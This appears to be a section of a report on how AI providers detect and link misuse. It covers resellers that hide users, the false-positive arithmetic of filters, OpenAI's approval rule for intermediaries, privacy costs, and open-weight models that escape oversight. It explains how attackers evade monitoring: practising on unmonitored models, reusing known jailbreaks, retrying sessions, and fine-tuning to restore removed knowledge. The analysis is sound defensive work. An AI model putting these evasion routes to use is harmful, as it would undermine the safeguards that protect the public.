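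Resellers make it much harder to link queries. A reseller buys access to a model and passes on other people's queries, so the provider may see thousands of users as one customer. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

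Suppose a reseller's account sends 100,000 queries a day, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of honest queries would flag about 145 queries a day, instead of the 50 expected from honest traffic. The provider could tell that something was wrong, but not who was responsible. Closing the account would also cut off customers who only wanted a lower price, while the attacker could move to another reseller.

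Since 20 November 2026, services that give others direct access to OpenAI's models have needed the company's approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Approved services must have protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and act consistently with one another. Apps that only use a model for their own features do not need approval. The rule should improve monitoring at legitimate intermediaries, but illegal resellers have no reason to apply for approval.

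Targeted organisations, like the providers of AI models, can link an attacker's actions. The National Cyber Security Centre notes that fast automated attacks generate a lot of "noise", which they can track even if they don't know which model the attackers used. But other analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it harder to recognise the same group by its tools.

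### Keeping records of honest users

A provider has to store queries to link them, and nearly all queries come from people who have done nothing wrong. Chen, Carlini and Wagner warned that keeping users' images for longer than necessary creates privacy risks. Their detector saves only the short codes and discards them after a fixed time or number of queries.

Conversations with a chatbot can reveal much more than the photographs in those experiments, including illnesses, legal troubles and company secrets. Short codes help less if an investigator has to read the original text to decide whether someone is dangerous. A provider can delete its records sooner, but then an attacker who waits long enough looks like a new customer. Some organisations may avoid the problem by running a model themselves, as Hugging Face did.

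### Attacks that need no practice

Linking queries cannot stop an attack that works the first time. Changes that fool one image classifier often fool others trained for the same task, so an attacker may be able to prepare an attack entirely on another model. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their detector cannot, by definition, catch such an attack, and they suggest combining the detector with a classifier trained to resist these attacks.

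The same gap exists for language models. An attacker may practise on a model that nobody monitors, or get a working jailbreak from someone who has already found one. In either case, the provider sees no suspicious history before the first harmful answer. Afterwards it can close the account, repair the filter and perhaps alert the police, but it cannot take the answer back.

Monitoring works best when the attacker has to keep using the model. Running an influence campaign or copying a model takes many queries over days or weeks, so a provider that detects the activity halfway through can prevent much of the harm. An attacker who needs only one set of instructions may finish before any pattern appears.

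### Models that anyone can download

Every measure in this section requires the attacker's queries to pass through a provider. But anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it privately, try attacks as often as their hardware allows, and leave no record with the developer. The developer cannot close an account or slow the answers, and fixing the next version does not change the copies people already have.

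Attackers are using this freedom. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that his company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. He said good supporting software can turn even easily available open models, such as China's DeepSeek, into powerful hacking tools. Johnson quotes him as saying that these older models' safeguards are easy to overcome, and that at worst an attacker can "just start a new session and try, try again".

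A developer who releases a model's weights has to build any lasting protection into the weights themselves. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this filtering was effective and selective in open-weight models that work with proteins, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. An attacker with suitable data and enough computing power may be able to restore some of what the developer left out, and can make as many attempts as their resources allow without anyone noticing.
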